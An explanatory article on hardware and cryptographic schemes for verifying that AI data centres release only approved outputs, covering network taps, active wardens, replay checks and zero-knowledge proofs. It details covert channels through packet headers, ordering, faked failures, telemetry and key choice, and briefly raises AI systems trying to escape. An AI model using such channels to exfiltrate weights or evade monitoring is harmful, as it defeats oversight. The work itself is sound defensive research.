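# Verifying that a compute cluster produces only approved outputs

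## What is being claimed, and who has to be convinced?

Output verification for a compute cluster tries to show an outside party that a large group of AI chips has released, and kept, only results that both sides agreed to beforehand. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence, under which rival states would have to show each other that their data centres follow common rules. Most of the technical proposals date from 2025 and 2026, though the security theory behind them is much older. Much of the equipment they call for exists only as a design or a prototype.

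Suppose an operator owns 10,000 AI chips. During the day, they run a chat model that an agreement permits. At night, when few people are chatting, the operator could use the same chips to train a new model that the agreement forbids. Eight hours a night for a year adds up to about four months of the whole cluster's time. An inspector who visits to count the chips and try the chat model will find nothing wrong, whether or not the operator is training the forbidden model at night.

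*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes its names for the two parties from computer security. The prover owns and runs the cluster and wants to show that it complies. The verifier demands evidence and does not trust the prover's hardware or software. The paper sets the threshold for "large-scale" computing at thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so the night shift's computing would count as large-scale on its own.

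The prover and the verifier distrust each other. The prover's models, code and customer data are worth stealing, so it will not give the verifier unrestricted access to its building and records. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) treats this conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some agreements. It also points out that a state may have to prove its own compliance while checking its rival's.

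### An adversary who must stay hidden

How good the evidence has to be depends on what the prover is willing to risk. Cryptographers had mostly considered two sorts of opponent, one who follows the rules but snoops and one who will do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell added a third between them, the covert adversary, who cheats only when they expect to get away with it. They had in mind settings such as business and diplomacy, where getting caught would be damaging. Their definition allows that cheating may be possible, but requires that the honest parties detect any attempt with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor.

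Their protocol shows why less work is needed. Two parties want to compute something from private inputs, and one of them prepares an encrypted version of the computation for the other to run. The preparer sends two copies, and the other party opens one at random to check that it was prepared honestly. A preparer who tampers with one copy has a one-in-two chance of being caught. If there are ten copies and the other party opens nine, the chance rises to nine in ten. Under the weakest version of the definition, the two-copy protocol needs only twice the work of one that assumes everybody follows the rules. At the time, very few protocols that could withstand a fully malicious party were efficient enough to use.

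A verifier may need to check only a small sample of a cluster's records if the operator has to stay hidden, because the operator must then evade detection every time. Suppose random checks give each night of forbidden training a 2% chance of discovery, independently of the other nights. The chance of going undetected for 150 such nights is 0.98^150, or about 5%. An openly hostile operator can attack as often as they like, so the verifier has to stop every attempt.

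The assumption that the risks are independent may not hold. An operator who has found a real flaw in the checking equipment, and has tested it privately on a copy, does not face a new 2% risk each night; the risk may always be close to zero. Some provers would also accept the risk of being caught. If success brings a gain G and discovery a loss L, a purely calculating prover will cheat whenever (1 − ε)G is greater than εL. At ε = 0.9, the gain has to be more than nine times the loss. A government that expected lasting military superiority from one secret training run might well think the gain was that large.

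In the basic model, the honest party learns that someone cheated but cannot persuade a judge of it. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model with a certificate that the honest party can publish and that a malicious party cannot fake. This would matter between states, since a government that makes an accusation will want its allies to believe it. Some failed checks will be caused by broken equipment. For ambiguous signs, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from requests for clarification and focused investigations to temporary pauses of a cluster and partial penalties.

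### Inside the cluster

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Several accelerators share a tray with one or more ordinary processors, and the trays slide into a tall metal cabinet called a rack. A large cluster fills many racks.

Data can be stored in several kinds of memory. On-chip memory is small, very fast and part of the accelerator. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the accelerator and holds the model while it runs. The ordinary processors have their own RAM. All of these lose their contents once the power has been off for a while. Solid-state drives (SSDs) are slower but hold more, and keep their contents without power, so a file can stay on one for months.

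Two networks connect the racks. The backend network carries the heavy traffic between accelerators working on the same job. The frontend network carries users' questions in and replies out, and it occasionally carries a model file.

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it behaves. Inference means running a model with its weights fixed. The model takes in text and produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training means repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the model. A day of chat produces many short texts, while months of forbidden training produce one large file of new weights, which takes up a terabyte if there are a trillion weights at one byte each. The operator gains from that file only if it leaves the cluster or if the new model runs there and its answers leave.

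The verifier will want records of all this that the prover cannot quietly rewrite. The standard tool is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, commonly of 256 bits. Change one letter of the data and the string comes out completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. So the prover can hand over the hash of tonight's traffic tonight. If the verifier asks for the traffic itself next month, the verifier hashes what arrives and compares. A hash that serves this purpose is a commitment: it fixes the data without revealing them. (Where the data are short or easy to guess, the prover has to mix in a random number first, or the verifier could simply hash every guess.)

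*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes committing in this way to all information that enters or leaves a data centre. A verifier can use a commitment to check that nobody altered a record afterwards, but not that the prover had no other records.

### Three claims in one

The statement that a cluster produces only approved outputs contains three separate claims.

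- The verifier knows and watches every path by which information can leave.
- An approved computation explains every recorded message. That is, an agreed program, run on recorded inputs, would have produced it.
- Nothing unapproved survives inside the cluster to leave later.

If any one of them is missing, the operator can still evade the verifier. If the verifier watches the cables but not the staff, a technician can carry the terabyte of weights out on a drive. If the verifier records every message but cannot explain it, the operator can leak the weights gradually in traffic that looks like chat. If no one examines the drives, the operator can keep the file there until the inspections end. The proposals therefore combine network taps, which copy or hash everything on a cable; replay, which reruns a recorded computation to compare the results; and memory wipes.

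The claim about leftovers matters even when every outgoing message has a proper explanation, because the other checks are imperfect and do not last for ever. A file left on the drives can leak slowly over many nights, or leave with the hardware when the operator sells it.

Even together, the three claims do not establish that the chips trained nothing at night. They establish that nothing came of it.

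### Correct but incomplete

Suppose the operator logs every chat, and the verifier re-runs the entire log and finds that every reply matches exactly. The operator may still have done the forbidden training and left it out of the log, so re-running the log can show that its entries are correct but not that it is complete.

Baker and colleagues separate these two properties in a scheme of four subgoals. Subgoal 1A is correctness, meaning that the prover did the declared work as declared. Subgoal 2A is completeness, meaning that the declared clusters have no large undeclared uses. The other two subgoals are to check whether honestly declared work obeys the rules (1B; a model might lack a required safety test, for instance) and whether the prover has undeclared clusters (2B). A prover who wants to cheat needs only one gap and will choose the one where discovery is least likely, so the scheme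 is roughly as strong as its weakest subgoal.

Completeness is the harder property to establish, because it is a claim that something is absent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an approach based on accounting for the chips' time. A data centre's operator keeps a register of the centre's work, lets the verifier test the register, and then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this last step non-trivial for most methods of classifying what chips are doing. The approach also leaves a margin in which small jobs can go undetected. Baker and colleagues add that small violations of different subgoals could combine into a large one, so they suggest setting each subgoal's threshold at half the overall threshold.

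The three claims above are about accounting for information instead of time, so the verifier can tolerate some unexplained hours on the chips as long as almost no unexplained bits leave the cluster. There is good reason to want both kinds of accounting, because they fail in different ways.

Neither helps with secret data centres, because even a perfect record of one building contains no evidence about a building the verifier has never heard of. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through their supply chain than search for hidden sites, since covert sites may be hard to detect and only a narrow chain of suppliers makes the chips. Secret sites still matter when verifying declared ones, because they are a natural destination for whatever leaks out.

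### Why the aim is a limit and not zero

No verifier can show that exactly zero unapproved bits got out. Equipment gives off faint physical signals, a repeated computation does not always match the original to the last digit, and random checks can miss violations. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not reliably distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

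The realistic aim is to limit the unexplained information in an output, meaning the number of bits that the approved program does not predict. A reply that the program fully determines contains no unexplained information, however long it is. If the verifier cannot tell which of two equally likely words the program would have chosen, that choice can carry one bit.

A ceiling on the leak rate can be good enough. The terabyte of forbidden weights is eight trillion bits, which would take a little over two hours to leak at a gigabit per second, three months at a megabit per second, and about 250 years at a kilobit per second.

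To keep the file from being sent out in full within twenty years, the limit has to be about 13 kilobits per second. If the model picks from a vocabulary of some 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so legitimate traffic to a thousand people receiving ten tokens a second each can reach 170 kilobits per second. Applying the limit to all traffic would therefore shut down the chat service, but applying it only to the unexplained part need not affect the service.

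Whether a given ceiling on the output rate is low enough depends on the size of the secret, and this kind of verification protects large secrets much better than small ones. At one kilobit per second, copying out the model weights would take centuries. But the same rate lets out about 11 megabytes a day, roughly the text of twenty novels. A password could leak in a second, and the gist of a training method or the conclusion of a night's forbidden research could leak within a minute or two.

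### Who wants this

The demand for verification comes mostly from people who want states to restrain AI development together and who expect no state to take another's word for it. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperation but neither can safely go first. They cite as a precedent the new methods for verifying missiles that helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. They judge that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort.

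The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic. It lists the split of computing power between training and inference among the things states could verify now or in the near future. Part of the difference comes from Harack and colleagues' deliberately worst-case assumptions, including that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty must still cover.

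Several proposals concern the case of the night shift. One of Scher and Thiergart's three policy goals is to show that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, with the United States and China as the obvious parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the same two states cap the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives an example of a claim worth proving, that a set of chips is doing inference and no training. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in verification.

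The most detailed political plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic summary by someone who wrote parts of the plan, the United States and China would locate 98.5% of existing chips and move them into data centres that each side can audit. *AI 2040* estimates that a country that cheated would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the missing 1.5%. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the cost of verification at perhaps 0.1–1% of each new data centre.

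Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan assumes the political transformation it depends on. He reports that its own authors give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and give the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. The objection seems fair, but it concerns whether states will ever ask for this evidence, not whether the evidence would be any good.

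The other reason to want it is to prevent theft. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one closely monitored data centre, because monitoring every copy is hopeless once copies have spread. Plan A extends the precaution to AI systems that might try to escape. Astral Codex Ten describes connections so slow that moving the weights out would take decades. In these cases the operator is usually on the verifier's side, and the opponent is an intruder, a disloyal employee or the model. The opponent has to stay hidden only until the copy is out, and may not care about being discovered afterwards. Deterrence therefore does little, and the limit on how much data can leave has to prevent the theft by itself.

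## How can everything that leaves by cable be recorded?

Before a verifier can limit what leaves a cluster, somebody has to record it. Devices that record cable traffic already exist, and the German stock exchange has dozens that capture and timestamp trading data. An exchange trusts its own recorders, but two rival states need a recorder that the prover cannot fool and that the verifier cannot use for spying.

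Cankaya and colleagues published a design for the Secure Gateway Device in April 2026. The device sits at the edge of the data centre, where it computes a commitment to everything that passes through and removes hidden signals from the parts of the traffic that nobody could check afterwards.

### One packet on its way out

Networks carry data in packets. Each packet has a payload, which is the content, and headers, which hold the information needed to deliver the packet and put the data back in order. Suppose the chat model's reply to a user begins with "Hello". A chat service that streams its replies may wrap each token in about 200 bytes of labels, so "Hello" travels in a payload of roughly that size.

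The packet leaves the server that ran the model, crosses the data centre's internal network and reaches the Secure Gateway Device still unencrypted. The machine that encrypts replies and decrypts incoming questions sits on the far side of the device, nearer the outside world. This is a good position because encryption uses many random numbers, in which a cheat could hide a message, and here the machine receives only traffic that the device has already cleaned.

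Inside the device, a component called the active warden rewrites the headers, because the sending computer can choose some fields almost freely and could hide data in them. A computer that opens a connection picks a port number from a range of about 28,000, which can carry up to 15 bits, and a 32-bit starting number for counting the data it sends. A cluster that opened a thousand connections a second could leak 47 kilobits per second through these two fields, enough to send out the terabyte of forbidden weights in less than five and a half years. The warden overwrites both fields with random values and sets padding, the filler in short packets, to zero.

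The warden uses random values instead of setting everything to zero, because an outsider who can predict a connection's starting number may be able to hijack the connection. The computer at the other end will reply to the port number that the warden made up, so the warden keeps a table and translates it back. For the counting numbers, it stores the difference between the original and the replacement and corrects every later packet by that amount. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this bookkeeping takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection.

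The gaps between packets and small changes in the light inside the fibre could also carry a signal. The device therefore converts the light into electrical data, holds the packets in a buffer, and sends them out again with its own laser on a fixed schedule. Cankaya, the paper's lead author, argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the delay this adds can be negligible compared with the 10 to 100 milliseconds a model typically needs for each token.

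A hash processor then computes a hash of the payload, usually together with the payloads of neighbouring packets. It ignores the headers, so the prover need not store them. The packet continues to the user, and the device sends the verifier only the hash, over a separate fibre. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* excludes even timestamps, because their last digits could carry a message. The prover and the verifier each record when every hash arrives, and the verifier can later pick hashes and demand the data that produced them.

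The user's question took the same route in the other direction, and the device hashed it too, because nobody could recompute the reply without the question. The device does not try to remove hidden messages from questions. People can type whatever they like, so a prover can easily get secret instructions into the cluster, and the design relies on stopping the results from getting out.

If each hash covered only one token, the verifier could easily work out the replies by hashing all 200,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary and matching the results token by token. Cankaya and colleagues consider an attacker who computes 200 trillion hashes a second, roughly the speed of a Bitcoin-mining machine, and can therefore make 5.2 × 10^20 guesses in a month. If 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, the attacker could try every plausible six-token sequence, or about half of the seven-token ones.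 They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each hash.

The figure of 1,000 candidates per position looks too favorable to the prover, because a good language model can often narrow down the next word much further. With ten candidates per position, the same number of guesses covers 20 tokens. The other suggestion, one hash for every hundred packets, is much safer.

### Glass instead of trusted chips

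Whichever side supplies this device's hash processor, the other will distrust it. The prover will suspect that the verifier's chip sends out trade secrets disguised as hashes, and the verifier will suspect that the prover's chip skips packets. A chip that both sides trust would solve the problem, but Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build such electronics for rival states, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

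The Secure Gateway Device relies on passive optical splitters. Manufacturers make the simplest kind by fusing the glass cores of two fibres, so that part of the light crosses from one into the other. A splitter contains no logic that could favour one party. Both parties can examine splitters under a microscope, or remove one without warning and send it to a laboratory.

The verifier supplies the hash processor, and a splitter on the processor's outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of every bit sent. The prover has the original payloads, so it can compute the same hashes and compare. This comparison would not catch a processor that sends correct hashes but varies their timing or brightness, so the hashes pass through a re-timing device that the prover controls. That device could alter the hashes, so a second splitter behind it sends a copy back to the hash processor for comparison.

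Splitters can also be used to check the warden. The prover would not want all its traffic to pass through a box that might edit the content, so Cankaya suggests placing splitters before and after the warden to show that it changes only what it should. Each side still has to trust its own chips, but not the other's.

It is less clear what should happen when two devices disagree. Somebody has to raise an alarm, and Cankaya lists securing an alarm channel against a hostile state as an open question. An alarm can also carry information out, because a verifier's device could leak one bit each time it produced a wrong result on purpose. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

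### Random numbers that neither side controls

The warden needs a constant supply of random values for the headers, and a party that chose those values could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol, which lets two parties who distrust each other produce a random number together. Each side generates a value with its own number generator and commits to it by sending a hash of it. After both hashes arrive, the two sides reveal their values and combine them by XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.

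Here is an example with four bits:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Prover's value | 1011 |
| Verifier's value | 0110 |
| Shared value (XOR) | 1101 |

Suppose the prover had wanted the shared value to be 0000. It would have needed to choose 0110, the same as the verifier, but it had to commit before it saw the verifier's value. It could only guess, with one chance in sixteen of being right. As long as the verifier picks at random, all sixteen results are equally likely whatever the prover does, and the same is true the other way round. (With values this short, each side would also have to mix a random string into its hash, to stop the other from trying all sixteen.)

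In a coin flip between two parties, whoever reveals last sees the result first and can fake a breakdown if they dislike it. In this design, the two sides prepare the values in bulk before the packets arrive, and the warden uses them in order. A party that wanted a different result would have to abandon a whole batch in full view of the other, and each refusal would give it about one bit of influence. Both sides can also check, through the splitters, that the warden used the next value in the queue.

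### Where the warden comes from

The warden takes its name from the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape. They are allowed to write to each other, but a warden reads every letter, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. A warden who only reads the letters may miss a hidden message, but an active warden also makes small changes to them, which can destroy the message even if the warden never finds it.

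Fisk and colleagues applied this to internet traffic in 2003, with a software prototype that kept whatever the recipient needed and standardised the rest. In 2020 Xing and colleagues at Rice University built a warden called NetWarden from a reprogrammed network switch. It handled links of 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues report that a switch of this type can track 200,000 connections at once.

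These earlier wardens were designed for settings where one party trusted the device, such as a company that had installed it on its own network. Under a treaty, the inspected party owns the cluster and suspects the warden of stealing its data. Cankaya and colleagues add the splitters and the coin flips to deal with this problem.

### What the pattern of traffic can still carry

After this cleaning, the prover still decides how much traffic to send and when. If a device on a 100-gigabit-per-second link releases packets in 10-millisecond windows, up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes fit into each window. By varying the number, the prover can send log₂(625,000), or about 19 bits, per window.

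That comes to 1.9 kilobits per second, so leaking the terabyte of weights would take more than 130 years. But a large site has several links. Cankaya estimates that the chat traffic of 200,000 GPUs (the accelerators that most AI clusters use) would be about 600 gigabits per second, enough to fill six links. Together, the six could leak about 11.5 kilobits per second, not far below the 13 that would leak the weights in twenty years.

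The order of the packets can carry much more information than their count. Studies of covert channels mostly consider a single stream of data, but the prover controls every stream leaving the building and can interleave them as it likes. Ten packets from ten different connections can leave in 3,628,800 different orders, which is enough to carry nearly 22 bits, more than the count of all 625,000 packets carries. Cankaya and colleagues don't estimate the capacity of the full channel, but a rough upper limit is easy to calculate. With a thousand open connections, the choice of which one sends the next packet carries about ten bits. A full link could then leak about 600 megabits per second, enough to send the terabyte in under four hours.

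The device can fix both channels by giving every connection a set number of packets per window and sending the connections in an order that the warden assigns. The prover then controls only when connections open and close, which carries far less information. However, a connection with nothing to send has to send filler, and a connection with a lot to send has to wait. The paper does not measure how much capacity this would waste, which depends on how uneven the traffic is.

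A prover can also leak information by faking hardware failures, because the point at which a reply is cut off can encode a message. Hardware does fail from time to time, so a faked failure can pass as a real one. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 interruptions in 54 days, or one for about every 50,000 hours of GPU time. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. If replies run to 8,000 tokens, each stopping point carries at most 13 bits, so 96 faked failures would leak roughly one kilobit a day.

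This estimate leaves out the choice of which GPU fails, which could add up to 18 bits per failure and raise the total to only about three kilobits a day. At one kilobit a day, leaking the terabyte would take about 22 million years, but a password could get out within a day. The verifier can check the records for suspicious failure rates. Cankaya and colleagues also suggest that the warden could add fake failures, which nobody outside could tell from real ones.

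Besides replies, clusters send operators readings such as temperatures and fan speeds, which nobody can check by recomputing them. If 100,000 GPUs each sent one reading a second, and the last two digits of each were uncheckable, those digits could carry about 660 kilobits per second, enough to send out the terabyte in under five months. The device hashes these readings but does not alter them. Cankaya and colleagues let the rules of the agreement set how many such readings may be sent, and Cankaya recommends sending summaries in a rigid format.

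With restrictions like these, Cankaya guesses that about 100 bits per second, or about a megabyte a day, could still get through the cables of a 100,000-GPU cluster. That would be an excellent result, but Cankaya calls the numbers behind this estimate informed guesses at best, because no data were available on what crosses the edge of an AI data centre. The device also does nothing to limit signals in the wording of the replies, which Cankaya and colleagues consider the largest remaining channel by far.

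### Keys that the prover chooses

The packet in the example was readable when it reached the device, but some data centres also encrypt traffic on their internal links. The device can then hash only the encrypted version. The prover has to store the keys with its records so that a checking facility can decrypt the records after the sessions that used those keys have ended.

If the prover may choose those keys freely, the choice can carry a message. Each 256-bit key can carry up to 256 bits, so a thousand new sessions a second could leak up to 256 kilobits per second, about five times what the header fields could leak if the warden did not overwrite them. Generating keys by a fixed rule would close the channel but could make the keys predictable and therefore insecure. Cankaya and colleagues suggest drawing keys from a stock that the two sides have produced by coin flip. They mention this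 only in a footnote, as something that may work, and it needs more study if encrypted links become common.

Encrypted links between accelerators may well become common. Cankaya reports that most frontier AI hardware does not encrypt these links, but that NVIDIA is moving towards chips that encrypt them and hide the keys even from the operator. The prover could not then decrypt its own records. A possible workaround is to have the tap decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic as it passes, which would make the device more complicated and probably slower.

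### The prover's archive

A hash is useful only while somebody still has the data it was computed from. The verifier keeps the hashes, and the prover must keep the payloads for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with every token in its own 200-byte wrapping. The cluster would send out 40 gigabytes a second, or 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). A year's output would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

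Those 45,000 drives hold only one copy of the data. Some will fail every year, and a prover that cannot produce a record fails the check, so it will want at least two copies. Even so, storage does not look like a serious obstacle, because nearly all of this data consists of labels around the tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes 18 bits, while its labels take 1,600. If the prover could rebuild the labels by a fixed rule, one copy of a year's replies would take up about 14 petabytes, or 500 drives.

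How much data the verifier must store depends on how many packets each hash covers. One hash per packet would take 200 petabytes a year, and one per hundred packets would take 2 petabytes. Using fewer hashes makes each check larger, because the prover has to reproduce everything a hash covers to match it. With one hash a month, a single check would require recomputing the whole month's work.

### Tested in software only

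Cankaya and colleagues simulated the device in Python, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. A single 100-gigabit link is about 2,500 times faster. This gap is probably not a serious problem, because others have built most of the parts to run at or near the necessary speed. Google processes 37 gigabits per second on one ordinary server. Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing the data on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. An FPGA that costs about $4,000 could hash about 410 gigabits per second with 13% of its logic.

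The equipment would also be cheap. Cankaya estimates that taps for a data centre the size of xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion, would cost $885,000. The estimate assumes a hundred times more traffic than the chat service alone would produce, but excludes guards and inspections, which may well cost more than the taps.

It is less clear whether the parts would work together and whether the full system would withstand a determined attack. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the design still needs empirical testing, and they want security specialists to try to break it. They think a demonstration could use just one AI server, one gateway and one checking server, and would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

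There seems to be no public report of a finished hardware version yet. The closest is a pilot at Amodo, which is combining network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 accelerators. According to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Amodo has also built a prototype that limits how fast a tray of accelerators can communicate, but this is a separate device with a different purpose.

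Amodo has also graded the field's progress. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for verification, lists Amodo's grades as "not started" for new types of tap and "not on track" for wardens against side channels. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* adds that making sure taps are properly installed is also "not on track". This is worrying because even a perfect recorder will miss the cluster's outputs if it is attached to the wrong cable.

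Nobody has built a warden hardwired into an FPGA either. A treaty would probably need one, because it would be harder to tamper with in the supply chain. The most advanced warden Cankaya knows of is NetWarden, the reprogrammed switch from 2020. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a later draft of Cankaya's working paper, calls the FPGA warden the engineering problem most ready for somebody to start on.

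## How is a recorded output traced to an approved computation?

The verifier has a hash of each recorded reply, but any of those replies could contain part of the forbidden model's weights, encoded as text. To check for this, the verifier picks some of the replies and has them recomputed.

### One challenge from start to finish

Cankaya traces how this would work for a single chat reply:

1. The network tap hashes the question and the reply, and the prover stores both. The prover also writes a list, called a manifest, of which hashes belong to which question and reply and which program produced the reply.
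2. Days or months later, the verifier picks hashes at random. It sends its choice into a sealed checking room, over a cable that can carry data in only one direction.
3. The prover supplies the data behind those hashes, the program with its weights, and the technical details needed to repeat the run. Machines in the room hash the data again and compare the results with the verifier's list.
4. The machines run the program on the recorded question.
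5. They compare the new reply with the recorded one and send out a short verdict.

The agreement needs a list of hashes of permitted programs and weights. Checking a program against such a list is much easier than judging whether an unfamiliar program is secretly training a model.

The tap does not detect where a reply begins or ends, so the verifier has to challenge a run of neighbouring hashes long enough to contain a whole reply. The verifier uses the manifest to find this run. The manifest does not have to be trusted, because the checking machines will detect a wrong label.

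The prover must commit to its replies before the verifier chooses which ones to check. Otherwise it could forge only the replies that the verifier won't check. The questions must be committed too, because a prover that could invent a question afterwards could explain any reply by claiming that the user had typed "Repeat the following text". The tap hashes each question when it arrives, so any text the user asked to have repeated must already have been outside the building, and the sender learns nothing by getting it back. A reply that passes the check therefore contains only what an approved program would produce from outside material, which excludes the results of secret training.

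The technical details include the type of chip, the software versions and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processed together. Baker and colleagues warn that even an honest prover's program can be hard to repeat exactly, because the results may depend on the hardware and its random behaviour. However, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that software can predict and reproduce the rounding differences.

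According to Cankaya, the prover fails the challenge outright if it cannot produce the data or if the data do not match the hash. If the new reply differs from the recorded one, the prover may have lied about the program or something may have broken, so the two sides have to investigate.

Relaxing the rule about missing data would be risky. A prover would like some allowance for disk failures, but a cheating prover could then claim to have lost exactly the records that would expose it. If the agreement forgives ten lost records, a cheating prover can expect to send eleven times as many forged replies before it is held accountable for one.

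### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − p, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges will find at least one false record with probability 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96%. This probability does not depend on the size of the cluster. As a rule of thumb, if k challenges all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that the share of false records is below 3/k. At that confidence, 300 passed challenges rule out a share of 1%, and 10,000 rule out 0.03%.

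Even a small percentage of a very large cluster's output is a lot of data, so these numbers are less reassuring than they seem. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers about 17 billion requests a day, which works out to about 2,000 tokens per request. One in a thousand of those replies is 17 million a day, which could carry 74 gigabytes at 17 bits per token.

If the verifier replays one reply in 1,000, a cheat can expect to send about 1,000 forged replies before a check catches one. A reply of 8,000 tokens at 17 bits per token holds 17 kilobytes, so the expected leak is about 17 megabytes. There is a 5% chance that the cheat gets 3,000 forged replies past the verifier, which would leak 51 megabytes.

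The same calculation works for any cluster. The expected leak is the amount of data in one forged reply divided by the share of replies the verifier checks. It doesn't depend on how slowly the cheat goes, provided the verifier keeps checking the same share. With 3,200 challenges a day, the verifier of Cankaya's fleet would check one reply in 5.3 million, and the expected leak would be about 23 gigabytes.

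It would still be fairly hard to send out the forbidden model this way. To send the whole terabyte in replies of 8,000 tokens, the prover would have to forge 59 million replies, and a verifier who replays one in 1,000 would expect to catch 59,000 of them. But a single forged reply can hold about 3,000 words, enough to summarise the findings of a night's forbidden research, and there is a 99.9% chance that the verifier never checks it.

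Checking more replies reduces the leak proportionally. If a replay takes as much compute as the original run, replaying one reply in 1,000 for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs takes 200 GPUs, and replaying one in 100 takes 2,000. Both rates are practical, but even at one in 100, a cheater who needs to send only one reply will probably succeed.

### Whose machine runs the check

The check needs the model's weights, a customer's question and the reply, all of which the prover wants to keep secret. The verifier must also be able to trust the result. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists three arrangements: the prover's hardware inside an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier's hardware inside an enclosure the prover controls, and zero-knowledge proofs, which need no shared machine.

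The paper also proposes a less strict test than an exact match. The prover must show that an approved computation predicts the recorded reply well, which limits the unexplained information in each token.

When the prover's own chips do the recomputing, the prover could rig them to output the recorded reply without running the program. The enclosure makes this difficult because the verifier controls what goes in and out of it. Cankaya suggests giving the fast, untrusted chips only the inputs and keeping the recorded reply on a small machine that the verifier trusts, which compares it with the chips' reply. Because the chips have no copy of the recorded reply, they can match it only by running the program.

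The technical details could still encode the answer. For instance, a log of batch sizes has one number for every token. If the sizes range up to 256, each number can carry 8 bits, nearly half the bits needed to specify a token. A fixed rule for forming batches would prevent this but would be somewhat slower.

The prover could lose secrets in this arrangement, because its weights are inside an enclosure that the verifier controls. The enclosure's walls could contain sensors that pick up faint signals from the chips. The prover would want to inspect the enclosure before use and keep the chips afterwards.

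If the verifier's hardware does the recomputing, the verifier can be more confident that the program ran. But the prover controls the enclosure and could try to open the machine or change its verdict on the way out. A digital signature and an optical splitter on the outgoing cable protect the verdict. Protecting the machine itself requires guards and inspections.

The risk to the prover's secrets is much greater here, because a rival's computer reads them in plain form. Cankaya notes that even a leak of a few bits could matter. Deliberate faults are a risk, as they are with the taps. If the two sides tolerate three faults in 3,200 challenges a day, the choice of which three challenges fail can carry about 32 bits, so the machine could leak a 256-bit encryption key in eight days. The two sides should therefore tolerate very few faults, and the machine must never leave the building with its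 memory intact.

Cankaya's preferred design combines the two. The prover, the verifier and a third party each put a small cluster in the same sealed room inside the prover's data centre. All three clusters receive the same data, and no verdict leaves the room until they agree. A cheat would have to defeat all three to get a false verdict out, so the machines should come from different supply chains and share as little software as possible. Any one of the three can block a verdict, but doing so triggers an investigation.

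Such a room could be as small as three racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre. However, every data centre would need one, and each room would be another place where secrets could leak. Sharing a few rooms between data centres would leave fewer places to guard, but the prover would have to send its most sensitive data to those rooms.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, since a warhead's owner has to prove what the warhead is without revealing its design. CIVET, built for this purpose, analyses a warhead's radiation on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows the inspectors only a pass or a fail. Rerunning a large language model takes far more complicated hardware, so Cankaya compares several machines instead of trusting one.

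### Proving without showing

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the problem of whose machine to use. It lets the prover convince the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the prover would show that it knows a question, a reply and a set of weights that match the given hashes, and that the approved program with those weights gives that reply to that question. The verifier would see the hashes and the proof, but not the question, the reply or the weights.

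To make such a proof, the prover rewrites the computation as a very long list of equations, called a circuit. It then uses cryptography to show that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. If the circuit and the cryptography are sound, the prover has practically no chance of proving a false statement. The prover also loses little secrecy, though most existing systems require it to publish the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, and some companies would regard that as a serious loss. Cankaya points to a method that also hides the architecture, but so far it works only for a type of network used mainly on images.

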